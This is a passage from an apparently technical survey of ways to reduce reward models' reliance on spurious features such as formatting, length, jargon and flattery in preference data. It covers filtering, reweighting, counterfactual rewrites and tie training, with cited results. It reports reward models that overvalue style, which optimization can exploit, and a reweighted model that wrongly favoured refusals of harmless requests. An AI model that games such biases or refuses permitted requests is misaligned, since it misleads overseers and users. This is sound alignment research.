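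Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*. They subtract the absolute size of the language model's margin from that of the reward model's, so a pair ranks highly if the reward model's margin is large and the language model's is still small. They compared the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, with a random 40%. Selecting by either margin alone helped, and the combination helped most, raising the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 for a Gemma model.

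One of their examples shows that the reward model can be wrong by a large margin. It scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. A rule that keeps pairs with large reward-model margins would keep this pair. The combined rule scores it only 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, because it lowers the scores of pairs on which the language model already has a strong preference.

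That safeguard fails if the two models share a bias, because a pair can then rank highly whenever the reward model's preference for a style is stronger than the other model's. The main experiments used ArmoRM as the reward model. ArmoRM had also produced the labels, and in tests by Zhang and colleagues it chose the version with bold type 98% of the time. The main text doesn't report the length or formatting of the selected pairs, and the AlpacaEval adjustment covers only the length of the trained model's responses. The gains are therefore evidence that the selected pairs help on these benchmarks, but not that the selection favors content over style.

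A pair's value also depends on what the model being trained can already do. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticizes existing selection methods for treating quality as a property of the data alone.

### When the contradicted labels really are mistakes

Annotators do misread responses and press the wrong button, and a margin filter can find some of these errors. It works best when the errors are random. If one label in ten flips at random in the 1,000-pair example, formatting's win rate falls from 80% to 74% and correctness's from 65% to 62%. The fitted weights shrink to 1.05 and 0.49, but their order stays the same. Random errors weaken the preferences a model learns but don't add new ones, so a model that would have learned the right preferences from clean labels can still help to find the wrong labels.

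*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) builds a method on this idea. The method first trains a model with ordinary DPO. Pairs keep their full influence if the model agrees with the label or disagrees only mildly. If the model strongly contradicts the label, the method reduces the pair's influence and can reverse the label. It then trains the model further and repeats the process.

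They tested it on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. A reward model compared the results with those of ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

The correction clearly protects against random flips. It also helps a little when no labels are flipped, so some of the benefit must have another source, perhaps correcting errors already in UltraFeedback or matching the judge's preferences more closely. It is rather weak at detecting bad labels. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the others, and at most half of its flags were correct.

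No method can do much better on close comparisons. Luo and colleagues show that if a pair's true margin is d, and a flipped label was as likely as an unflipped one, even a perfect judge of a single label will be wrong about whether it was flipped with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The error is 35% at a margin of 0.62 and falls to 1% at a margin of about 4.6. A vote against a modest preference may be a slip or a real opinion. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found that the margins on minority preferences stayed negative and fell further during DPO, so a filter that deletes contradicted labels would tend to delete those preferences too. In Community Alignment, it could delete the votes of the estimated 18% of annotators who prefer paragraphs to bullet points.

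The method's mathematical guarantees require the first model to point in roughly the right direction. Luo and colleagues explain that errors tied to a feature can break this condition even when they affect a minority of pairs. Training then pulls the first model towards the feature, and later rounds keep it there. In simulations with such errors, the method reduced the overall error in the weights from 0.67 to 0.53. But the direction of the weights determines how the model ranks responses, and the error in direction fell only from 0.59 to 0.57. For a model trained on the correct labels, it was 0.15.

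The language-model experiment didn't include this kind of error. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also tests its method only on randomly swapped labels. Success in such tests is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle a spurious feature. If the annotators in the 1,000-pair example chose formatted answers out of habit, the first model will favor formatting, and the labels it contradicts most strongly will be the 140 from annotators who resisted the habit.

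## What does reweighting the pairs achieve?

Reweighting makes some pairs count more than others in the training loss. It can remove a model's preference for a spurious feature without deleting pairs or changing labels, but only if the data includes some pairs in which the response with the feature was rejected. The rarer those pairs are, the more the result depends on a handful of them.

The weighted loss is

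L = Σ wᵢ · (−log σ(mᵢ)) / Σ wᵢ,

where mᵢ is the margin on pair i and wᵢ is how much that pair counts. Equal values of w give ordinary training, and a value of zero deletes the pair.

### Weighting the 1,000 pairs

In the original 1,000-pair example, the formatted answer won 560 of the 700 formatting pairs and the plain answer won 140. If each plain win counts four times, both sides total 560, and the model's formatting weight falls from 1.39 to zero. The correctness weight stays at 0.62.

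The price is a smaller effective sample size, which is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For the formatting pairs this gives 1,120² / (560 + 140 · 16) = 448, so the 700 weighted pairs determine the formatting weight as precisely as 448 equally weighted, evenly split pairs would. Deleting 420 formatted wins also brings the formatting weight to zero, but leaves only 280 pairs.

Suppose formatted answers had won 686 of the 700 pairs. Each of the 14 plain wins would then have to count 49 times, and the effective sample would be about 55. In general, with a formatted wins and b plain wins, the effective sample after balancing is 4ab / (a + b), which is always less than 4b. With 14 plain wins, it stays below 56 however many formatted wins the developer collects. One careless choice among the 14 would count as much as 49 formatted wins, and if most of the 14 plain answers also happened to be short, the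 model would learn to favor short answers.

If formatted answers had won all 700, no weight would help, because there would be no plain wins to multiply. *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that weighting also can't supply outcomes the data lacks when estimating treatment effects. Preference data has this problem when one fixed model writes every chosen response, because the weaker model's answer never wins.

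In real datasets, how often a feature wins varies with the kind of prompt. Suppose the formatted response won 686 of 700 pairs on requests for code and 560 of 700 on requests for letters. Inverse-probability weighting divides each pair's weight by the probability of its outcome for that kind of prompt. This balances formatting within both kinds, but each of the 14 pairs in which a plain response won on code gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls from 1,400 pairs to about 196.

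Medical statisticians often face this problem when nearly all patients of one kind receive the same treatment. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026) describes an alternative that weights each patient by the probability of the treatment they did not receive. Applying this method to the preference pairs gives weights between 0.02 and 0.98. Formatting is just as balanced, and the effective sample size rises to about 503. But the code prompts supply only 11% of the total weight, so the model learns less from them.

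### What the developer has to know first

All these calculations require naming the feature and measuring it in both responses of every pair. A script can count list items, but detecting flattery requires a classifier, which makes mistakes.

Suppose the 700 pairs differ in flattery instead of formatting, with the same counts, and the classifier picks the wrong response as the more flattering one in 10% of pairs. It will label 518 pairs as flattering wins and 182 as plain wins, so the developer counts each labeled plain win about 2.85 times. Because some of those are actually flattering wins, the model's weight on flattery falls only to 0.58. The developer's figures would still show a perfect balance because they come from the same classifier.

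In a study from another field, reweighting removed only part of the error. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) used inverse-probability weights to correct an evaluation restricted to problems that a model had solved, then compared the result with a direct measurement on all the problems. One way of estimating the weights removed 23% of the error and another removed 34%.

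If the feature partly reflects quality, balancing the pairs by weight can make the model penalize a feature that annotators ignored, even when the classifier is correct. Flipping or deleting pairs can do the same. The developer should leave pairs unchanged when the feature reflects quality, but recognizing them requires a measure of quality.

Balancing the data by length has a similar effect. In experiments by Bu and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), it weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where annotators favored the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled.

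### Why weights fade during long training

Until 2018, machine-learning researchers mostly assumed that weighting the loss would work in neural networks as it does in simpler models. The toy reward model can't fit both a formatted win and a plain win, so the weights determine the compromise between them. A large network can memorize details of individual examples and fit them all, so no compromise is needed.

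The weights then stop mattering because of how the logistic loss behaves at large margins. A pair with weight w and a large margin m contributes a gradient of size about w · e^(−m), so weighting it by w has the same effect as lowering its margin by ln w, which is 1.39 for a weight of 4 and 3.9 for a weight of 49. In a network that fits every example, margins keep growing as training continues while ln w stays fixed, so the adjustment eventually becomes negligible.

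Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed the effect of weighting fade in a network trained to tell cats from dogs. They made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. Penalizing large network parameters (L2 regularization) preserved some of the effect, but its size then depended on the strength of the penalty as well as on the class weights. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the fading.

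Group balancing was the most effective remedy. A group is a combination of a label and a spurious feature, such as blond men in a dataset of celebrity photos where most blond people are women. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to recognize blond hair and weighted the photos so that every group counted equally. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group, the one with the highest error rate. Networks large enough to fit all the training photos misclassified more than 60% of theirs. But when Sagawa and colleagues instead deleted photos until all groups were the same size, keeping only 3.4% of the data, a large network misclassified 15.1% of its worst group.

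Their explanation is that networks tend to learn the solution that requires the least memorization. A network that relies on gender has to memorize only the exceptions, such as the blond men. Giving the exceptions more weight doesn't change how many there are, but deleting photos from the common groups makes gender a less useful shortcut.

Later work qualified both halves of this result. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that let weights keep their influence by falling off polynomially instead of exponentially. For example, if a pair's gradient shrinks with the margin m as 1/m², a weight of 4 doubles the margin at which that gradient falls to the level of a pair with weight 1, and doubling still matters when margins are large. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*,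 found that balancing by either deletion or reweighting matched more complicated methods, and that knowing the groups mattered most for choosing among trained models.

That choice may explain why reweighting did well. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out that Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to tune their training extensively. When LaBonte and colleagues trained for a long time with standard settings, the benefits of reweighting collapsed on the celebrity photos and on a set of toxic comments, though they balanced the classes rather than the groups. Well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse. Deleting examples from the larger class failed on a dataset of bird photos, where it also removed many of that class's few birds with unusual backgrounds. Combining partial deletion with more frequent sampling of the smaller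 class did better than either method alone on two of the three datasets.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied a fix that takes less compute because it retrains only a network's final layer, using held-out data. It helped only when the held-out data had a better balance of groups than the training data.

Developers usually train a reward model on each pair only once or twice, so fading is probably a minor problem. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT to recognize paraphrases, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to lose their effect, compared with the usual three or four passes of training. None of these studies used preference pairs, though, and the weights may lose their effect if a developer trains a reward model for many passes.

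### Lowering the weight of pairs that depend on style

A developer can check how much the model relies on style in each pair instead of counting wins for each feature. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this throughout training.

Before training, simple rules rewrite each chosen response in up to four ways, or six for code. The rules remove Markdown, cut repetition, replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones, and shorten responses that are much longer than the rejected response. Each rewrite must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original. The minimum is higher for math and code, where the rewrite must also keep every number.

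The first 5% of training is ordinary. After that, the current reward model scores the rewrites at each step, and the method calculates a sensitivity s for each pair. This is the average change in the margin when a rewrite replaces the chosen response, plus a penalty for each rewrite that scores below the rejected response. The pair then counts

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

in the loss. A pair with no acceptable rewrite keeps its full weight.

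In the 1,000-pair example, removing the formatting from a winning formatted answer lowers the margin by exactly the formatting weight. The 140 plain wins have no formatting to remove, so they count fully. As training shrinks the formatting weight, the formatted wins regain influence, and the weight settles at 0.56. That is just below the correctness weight of 0.62, so a correct plain answer now narrowly beats a wrong formatted one. The method doesn't remove the bias completely, because its correction weakens along with the bias. For the same reason, it wouldn't create a penalty in the earlier example where annotators ignored formatting, because at a formatting weight of zero, removing formatting changes no margin and every pair counts fully.

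The formula has two weaknesses. First, it penalizes any reliance on style, so it discounts even pairs in which a list made the answer better. Second, the penalty applies whenever the rejected response outscores the rewrite, even if the rejected response already outscored the original. Pairs whose labels contradict the model's scores can therefore lose influence, although they may be the ones that show that a feature is unreliable.

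Liu and colleagues trained reward models from two sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, with one pass through the human-labeled HelpSteer3 data. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the incorrect response has the more elaborate style, reweighting raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the easy comparisons, where style favors the correct response, hardly changed. The smaller model also improved by 3.8 points when the styles matched, which suggests that it became better at judging content. The tables don't include the spread across repeated runs, so the smaller gains may be noise.

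When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, accuracy on the hard comparisons fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. At that point the model hasn't learned which features to rely on, so its responses to the rewrites are a poor guide. Recalculating the sensitivities more often steadily improved the results. The full method increased training compute by about 12%.

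### Choosing weights by their predicted effect

Patterning works backwards from the behavior the developer wants. It estimates how each pair affects that behavior, then solves for the weights that should produce it. *Patterning* (2026) introduced the idea with small models, for example by speeding up or delaying the formation of a particular circuit. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied it to a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using 74,508 pairs from the Skywork collection.

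They first trained an ordinary reward model, then sampled many slightly altered versions of its parameters that still fit the training data well. For every pair, they checked whether the versions with a lower loss on that pair also tended to have a lower loss on RM-Bench's easy, normal or hard comparisons. If a lower loss on the pair goes with a lower loss on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve the model there. This yields three predicted effects for each pair, which the paper calls susceptibilities. The weight of pair j is

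wⱼ = 1 + α · χⱼᵀ (χχᵀ)⁻¹ d,

where χⱼ lists the pair's three effects, χ is the table of effects for all pairs, d is the desired change in the three losses, and α sets the strength. The matrix in the middle corrects for overlap between the effects. Wang and colleagues chose d = (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on easy comparisons and a lower loss on normal and hard ones. They then trained a new reward model with these weights.

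Some weights came out negative. A negative weight would push the model away from a pair's label, and the push would grow stronger the further the model moved. Wang and colleagues therefore swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs and used the weight's absolute value. They did this for 5.3% of the pairs, so the method partly relabels the data.

They also tried a finer target with separate goals for each of five domains, and a baseline that set the weights from the difference in length alone. The table shows accuracy before and after reweighting. The patterning figures are averages over five runs, and the length baseline figures come from one run.

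| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, three goals | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% | 77.4% → 76.0% |
| Patterning, fifteen goals | 87.6% → 82.0% | 70.6% → 71.2% | 42.4% → 52.6% | 77.4% → 73.1% |
| Length only | 87.6% → 46.3% | 70.0% → 66.7% | 42.0% → 72.0% | 74.0% → 64.6% |

With three goals, the model lost about as much on easy comparisons as it gained on hard ones. Some loss is expected, since a preference for elaborate answers helps on easy comparisons. But accuracy also fell slightly when styles matched, so the model relied less on style without becoming better at recognizing correct answers. The length baseline overcorrected, producing a model that did better when the correct answer was the plainer one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker version might have worked better.

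The goals and the main test both came from RM-Bench, so the gains mostly show that the weights did what they were designed to do. Accuracy fell on RewardBench 2, which is a more independent check, though Wang and colleagues consulted it when they chose the settings.

The three-goal version also greatly reduced accuracy on some harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In RM-Bench, the correct response to these requests is a helpful answer and the incorrect one is a refusal. When the helpful answer was also the more elaborate one, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. The longer response in these pairs was better because it answered the question, but the method had cut the pairs' average weight to 0.27 and reversed 27%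 of their labels. Restoring the pairs to a weight of 1 reduced the loss from 44 points to 13 and preserved the gain on hard comparisons.

The calculation took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, but the weights can be reused within a model family. The same weights, without recalculation, raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain in a Llama model was only 2.8 points.

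Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues used their reward models to train a language model, so it is unknown whether the improvements would survive optimization, which searches for whatever the reward model still overvalues.

Both methods also leave many errors. For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that reaches 86.5% on the hard comparisons. It comes from a series trained on 26 million curated pairs. The model differs from the reweighted models in more than its data, but the gap suggests there is a lot to gain from pairs missing from the smaller datasets.

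## What can new pairs do that filtering and reweighting cannot?

New pairs can supply comparisons that the dataset lacks. No pair in the 1,000-pair example sets a correct plain answer against a wrong formatted one, and neither deleting nor reweighting can produce such a pair. New pairs can also supply missing outcomes. If formatted answers had won all 700 formatting pairs, reweighting couldn't stop the formatting weight from growing without limit. Adding 700 more formatting pairs, half of them won by the plain answer, would bring the count to 1,050 to 350, and the weight would settle at 1.10.

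The table shows what the toy model learns when a developer adds pairs to the original 1,000. A flipped pair is a copy of one of the 200 correctness pairs with formatting added to the losing answer. A formatting tie has two equally correct answers, one formatted and one plain, and a coin toss decides the winner. An error pair has a correct answer and a copy of it with a deliberate mistake, and the correct answer always wins. The figures are for the case where the answers in the correctness pairs are all plain and the coin tosses split evenly.

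| Pairs added | Correctness weight | Formatting weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| 200 flipped pairs | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 600 flipped pairs | 0.58 | −0.21 |
| 700 formatting ties | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2,800 formatting ties | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 200 error pairs | 1.55 | 1.39 |

Every flipped pair counts against formatting, so 200 flipped pairs lower the formatting weight more than 700 ties do. But too many make the weight negative, and with 600 the model penalizes formatting. Ties can't push the weight below zero, but each additional tie lowers it by less. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 7,700 ties, and no number of ties would bring it to exactly zero. Error pairs don't change the formatting weight, but they raise the correctness weight above it.

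### Adding the unwanted feature to the losing response

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favored jargon and padding that people disliked, and tried to correct the models with new pairs in which the response with such a feature loses. For each feature, they searched the Skywork data for pairs in which neither response had it. They then had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response and kept the original chosen response as the winner. For example, if "Four minutes" had lost to a correct answer about boiling eggs, "Four minutes of thermal immersion" would lose to it too. The new pairs needed no new labeling, because a response that lost without jargon should still lose with it.

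They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary comparisons from LMArena so the training data wouldn't be too unusual. They trained the four existing reward models a little further, separately for each feature. Average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a model disagreed with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

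The averages combine quite different results. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

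Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slightly worse results for lists and sycophancy to overcorrection. The models already chose lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic responses less often, so training them to choose either less often moved them away from people's choices. Every pair in the sets for length, vagueness and sycophancy was flipped, so only the amount of training limited the correction. The toy model also overcorrects with 600 flipped pairs.

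The labels are also less certain for lists than for jargon, because turning a muddled answer into a list may improve it. And GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected responses, so a reward model could have lowered its loss by learning to give GPT-4o's style lower scores. The evaluation partly rules this out, since GPT-4o rewrote both versions of each test response.

One set of pairs can target several features. Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled 500 flipped pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. The models then chose the longer version 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1% (people chose it 33.7%), and their skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human 20.9%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. But the developer still has to tell GPT-4o which feature to add.

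### Borrowing responses from other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add pairs without naming any feature. Suppose the dataset has a chosen and a rejected response to the question about eggs. They shuffle the dataset twice to bring in four responses to two other prompts, perhaps one about blocked drains and one about train tickets. They label each egg response as better than each of the four others, which makes eight pairs. The four off-topic responses make six more pairs among themselves. They call these pairs neutral and label them as ties, because neither response answers the question about eggs.

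In the eight pairs with an on-topic winner, half the winners were originally chosen and half were originally rejected, and the same is true of the losers. So even if bold type is more common in chosen responses throughout the dataset, it will be equally common among the new winners and the new losers. This balance holds for any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, including ones nobody has thought of.

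There are fourteen new pairs for every old one, and most are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 pairs and ran it on a random half of the new ones. They kept a pair only if the model's predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label, where ties were labeled 0.5. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs.

The new reward model averaged 84.2% accuracy on RewardBench, up from 80.6%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat comparisons and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning, which covers math and code. Liu and colleagues suggest that features like formatting were less of a problem in math and code to begin with. The design of the new pairs may also have contributed to the drop. Each pair ranks a relevant answer above an irrelevant one, even if the relevant answer is wrong, so the pairs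 teach a model to reward relevance but can't teach it which of two relevant answers is correct.

In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues planted a spurious feature by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses before training. They then added the phrase to some of the candidates in best-of-N sampling, and the ordinary reward model was more likely than the new one to select responses that had it.

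Each reward model also labeled data for DPO. Labels from the new one raised the language model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5%. The unadjusted rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, while responses shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. Most of the length-adjusted gain therefore came from shorter responses that won about as often. ODIN, which targets only length, reached a length-adjusted rate of 48.3%, so covering every feature at once helped only modestly on this benchmark.

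The neutral pairs seem to have contributed very little. Without them, the length-adjusted win rate was 51.7%, and the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, was slightly higher (8.44 against 8.31). Nearly all of the benefit came from the pairs with an on-topic winner. Singhal and colleagues' mismatched pairs, which halved the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT, also had on-topic winners.

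### Why a coin toss lowers a weight

It may seem that ties with random labels should have no effect, because half of them pull the formatting weight up and half pull it down. But training pulls harder on the pairs that a model gets wrong. At a weight of 1.39, the toy model gives the formatted answer an 80% chance of winning. If the coin favors the formatted answer, the pair pulls the weight up with a strength of 0.2. If it favors the plain one, the pair pulls the weight down with a strength of 0.8. On average that is a downward pull of 0.3. For a margin of m, the average pull towards zero is

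½ · tanh(m / 2),

which shrinks as the margin shrinks and disappears when the model is indifferent. The correctness weight feels no pull at all, because the two answers are equally correct.

Ties therefore avoid an error that balancing can introduce. In the earlier example, where annotators ignored formatting but better answers tended to have it, evening out the wins created a penalty on formatting. Ties would have left the formatting weight at zero, while flipped pairs would have made it negative.

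Moya and colleagues proposed tie training as a remedy for the spurious weights that their theory predicts. It requires no change to the DPO loss, since each tie enters the data as an ordinary pair with a randomly chosen winner. They also worked out how much the weights shrink. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, b the mean squared difference in a spurious feature among them, and t the same quantity among the ties. If every spurious feature varies independently and by the same amount, the size of the spurious weights falls to at most this fraction of what it was:

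α·b / (α·b + (1 − α)·t).

In the 1,000-pair example, b is 0.7 and t is 1. With 700 ties, α is 0.59 and the fraction is one half. With 2,800 ties, α is 0.26 and the fraction is one fifth. The original weight from the small-margin equation was 1.2, so the predicted weights are 0.6 and 0.24. The exact weights are 0.62 and 0.24.

The general theorem applies even when the features vary unequally. Under it, adding ties can't increase the spurious features' overall contribution to the margins, and reduces that contribution if the ties vary in a direction the model relies on. With a single spurious feature, and if quality behaves the same way in training and in use, the harm from a change in that feature can't grow either. With several spurious features, the theorem limits only the worst case, so a particular change could still do more harm than before.

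The proof assumes a log-linear policy, small margins, bounded features and weights, and deployment conditions that don't differ too much from training. It also requires a technical regularity condition and ties whose responses are exactly equal in quality. Language models meet few of these conditions, so the case for training them on ties depends on experiments.

In linear models with five quality features and five spurious ones, the measured reduction followed the formula closely. Moya and colleagues then tested ties on the small neural network that had picked the better response only about 25% of the time once they reversed the spurious correlation. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, this rose to about 70%, with no loss on data like the training set. The benefit appeared only with enough data, because ordinary estimation error hid it in small datasets.

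For the hotel task, they looked for pairs of hotels that were nearly equal in quality and differed as much as possible in the spurious features. These are the language model's accuracies with and without such ties:

| Spurious correlation at test time | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Absent | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

These were only near-ties, so the ties don't need to be exact. The last two figures in the right-hand column are a little odd, though, because a model that ignored the spurious features should do about equally well whether their correlation with quality is absent or reversed. The higher score under reversal may mean that the model had started to penalize those features slightly, or the two test sets may differ in difficulty.

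### Choosing which ties to add

The toy model needed 2,800 ties to correct 1,000 pairs, which would be expensive with real data. But some ties change the model much more than others. If a model already gives both responses the same reward, training on the tie changes nothing. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues show how to pick the useful ties from a larger pool.

Their first method estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much giving that tie a small weight in training would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. Influence depends on the size of the margin and on whether the tie moves the weights in a direction that reduces this reliance once the rest of the model has readjusted. Some ties increase it instead. Calculating influence requires a gradient for every tie, an estimate of the loss function's curvature, and a separate set of ties for measuring the reliance.

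The second method uses only the margin. The developer trains a model on the original pairs, measures how differently it rewards the two responses in each tie, and keeps the ties with the largest differences. If the spurious differences in the pool follow a bell curve and vary in the same way as those in the original data, a tie's expected influence is proportional to

m · tanh(m / 2).

A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about twelve times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. Liu and colleagues filtered their neutral pairs in a similar way. They dropped a tie if the model gave each response between a 30% and a 70% chance of being preferred, which means a margin below about 0.85.

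Moya and colleagues could calculate influence exactly in the log-linear model. In each run with that model, they added 500 ties one at a time and retrained after each. The predicted effects were off by about 4% overall and had the right sign 99.8% of the time. The margin method, which takes less compute, was nearly as good as influence at choosing sets of ties. The table compares the margin method with random selection on accuracy when the spurious correlation is reversed.

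| Setting | Ties chosen by margin | Random ties that did no better |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear model | 100 | about 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Language model, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Language model, emojis | 500 | 750 |

The hotel task was a harder version of the earlier one. With ordinary DPO, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model got 30.5% right when the correlation was reversed. Adding 500 random ties to its 5,000 training pairs raised its accuracy to 74.6%, and adding 500 ties chosen by margin raised it to 92.1%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 12.7% to 27.2% with random ties and to 62.6% with ties chosen by margin, though Moya and colleagues ran the Qwen comparison only once.

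The emoji task is closer to real preference data. Moya and colleagues took human-labeled pairs of one safe and one unsafe response and added up to eight small blue diamonds to each response. The safe response nearly always got more diamonds in training. To make a tie, they paired a safe response with the same text without diamonds. With 500 ties, accuracy under reversal was 68.4% when they chose the ties by margin and 59.3% when they chose them at random.

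Even with all 2,000 ties in the pool, the model was right 84.0% of the time when the diamonds were uninformative and 75.5% when they were misleading, so it still relied on them somewhat. The ties also lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6% on pairs where the diamonds pointed to the safe response. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since the diamonds helped on those pairs.

Ties worked best when they were in the data from the start. On the hotel task, a model trained on the original pairs and all 2,000 ties together reached 95.3% under reversal. A model trained first on the original pairs, then again with the ties included, reached 80.2%. With only 100 ties, the retrained model did better, at 67.3% against 55.9%. A developer who discovers a bias late may have to restart preference training to get the full benefit.

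### Where true ties come from

In these experiments, Moya and colleagues knew the spurious features and could change them at will. They call constructing ties at scale an open problem. Developers who know the feature can edit it directly, as with the diamonds, and those who only suspect a few features can ask a language model to vary each one while preserving the content. These edits can fail in the same ways as other rewrites. If shortening the egg answer removes the tip about cold water, training on the pair teaches the model that the tip has no value.

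Developers who can't name the spurious feature could use Liu and colleagues' neutral pairs, but the theory behind tie training doesn't cover those pairs. Moya and colleagues point out that two responses to different prompts usually differ in more than spurious features. If one response is careful and the other sloppy, labeling the pair a tie also lowers the weight on care.

Another option is to let annotators mark two responses as equally good. Many of these pairs would differ in length, layout and tone, so training on them could reduce the model's reliance on several spurious features that nobody had listed. The winner of a tied pair is also picked at random, so a slight preference for formatting can't decide the label, as it could if annotators had to choose between two nearly equal responses.

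Formatting can still affect which pairs the annotators call equal. Suppose they value formatting as much as correctness and therefore call it a tie when one answer is wrong but formatted and the other is correct but plain. Adding 700 such ties to the 1,000-pair example lowers the formatting weight only from 1.39 to 1.22 and raises the correctness weight from 0.62 to 1.10. The ties pull the two weights towards each other because the annotators value both features equally, and they would do so even if formatting had no value to users.

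An acknowledged limit of the method is that ties retain the errors of the standard used to judge them. A slow, careful judge can still provide ties that correct for what misleads a hasty one. For instance, an annotator with time to check facts won't call a confident error and a hedged correct answer equal. But if a falsehood is persuasive enough to fool the careful judge too, the judge will mark the pair as a tie, and the model will learn to treat it as one.

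### Changing only the quality

A developer may find it easier to describe what makes a response good than to list everything that shouldn't matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) introduces Crome, a method for this situation. Crome pairs a response with a version changed in one quality, such as factuality, to make a reward model more sensitive to that quality. It combines these pairs with ties, some made by replacing the question so that both responses become irrelevant.

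The error pairs in the toy example are of the first kind. To make one from the egg answer, a developer changes only the boiling time. The label is reliable because the developer put the error there. Two hundred such pairs raise the correctness weight to 1.55, just above the formatting weight, so a correct plain answer beats a wrong formatted one 54% of the time. The formatting bias hasn't changed, and it will still decide comparisons where the answers differ less in quality than a right answer and a wrong one do.

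Small edits also provide examples of a difference that is hard to learn from ordinary pairs, where the wrong answer usually differs from the right one in many ways that are easier to learn. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. If the rest of the response still assumes the original fact, a model can learn to detect contradictions instead of falsehoods. A developer can reduce this risk by rewriting the affected passages, but each change adds another difference between the two responses.

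### Asking for the reason

Stated reasons can also distinguish between explanations that a label alone cannot, without requiring a new pair. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tested this on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube always had the same color, so a reward model could predict every label from color alone. Each label came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger".

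The method, ReCouPLe, uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction ψ in the same space as the reward model's representation φ of the robot's behavior. It then splits the representation into a part along that direction,

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ,

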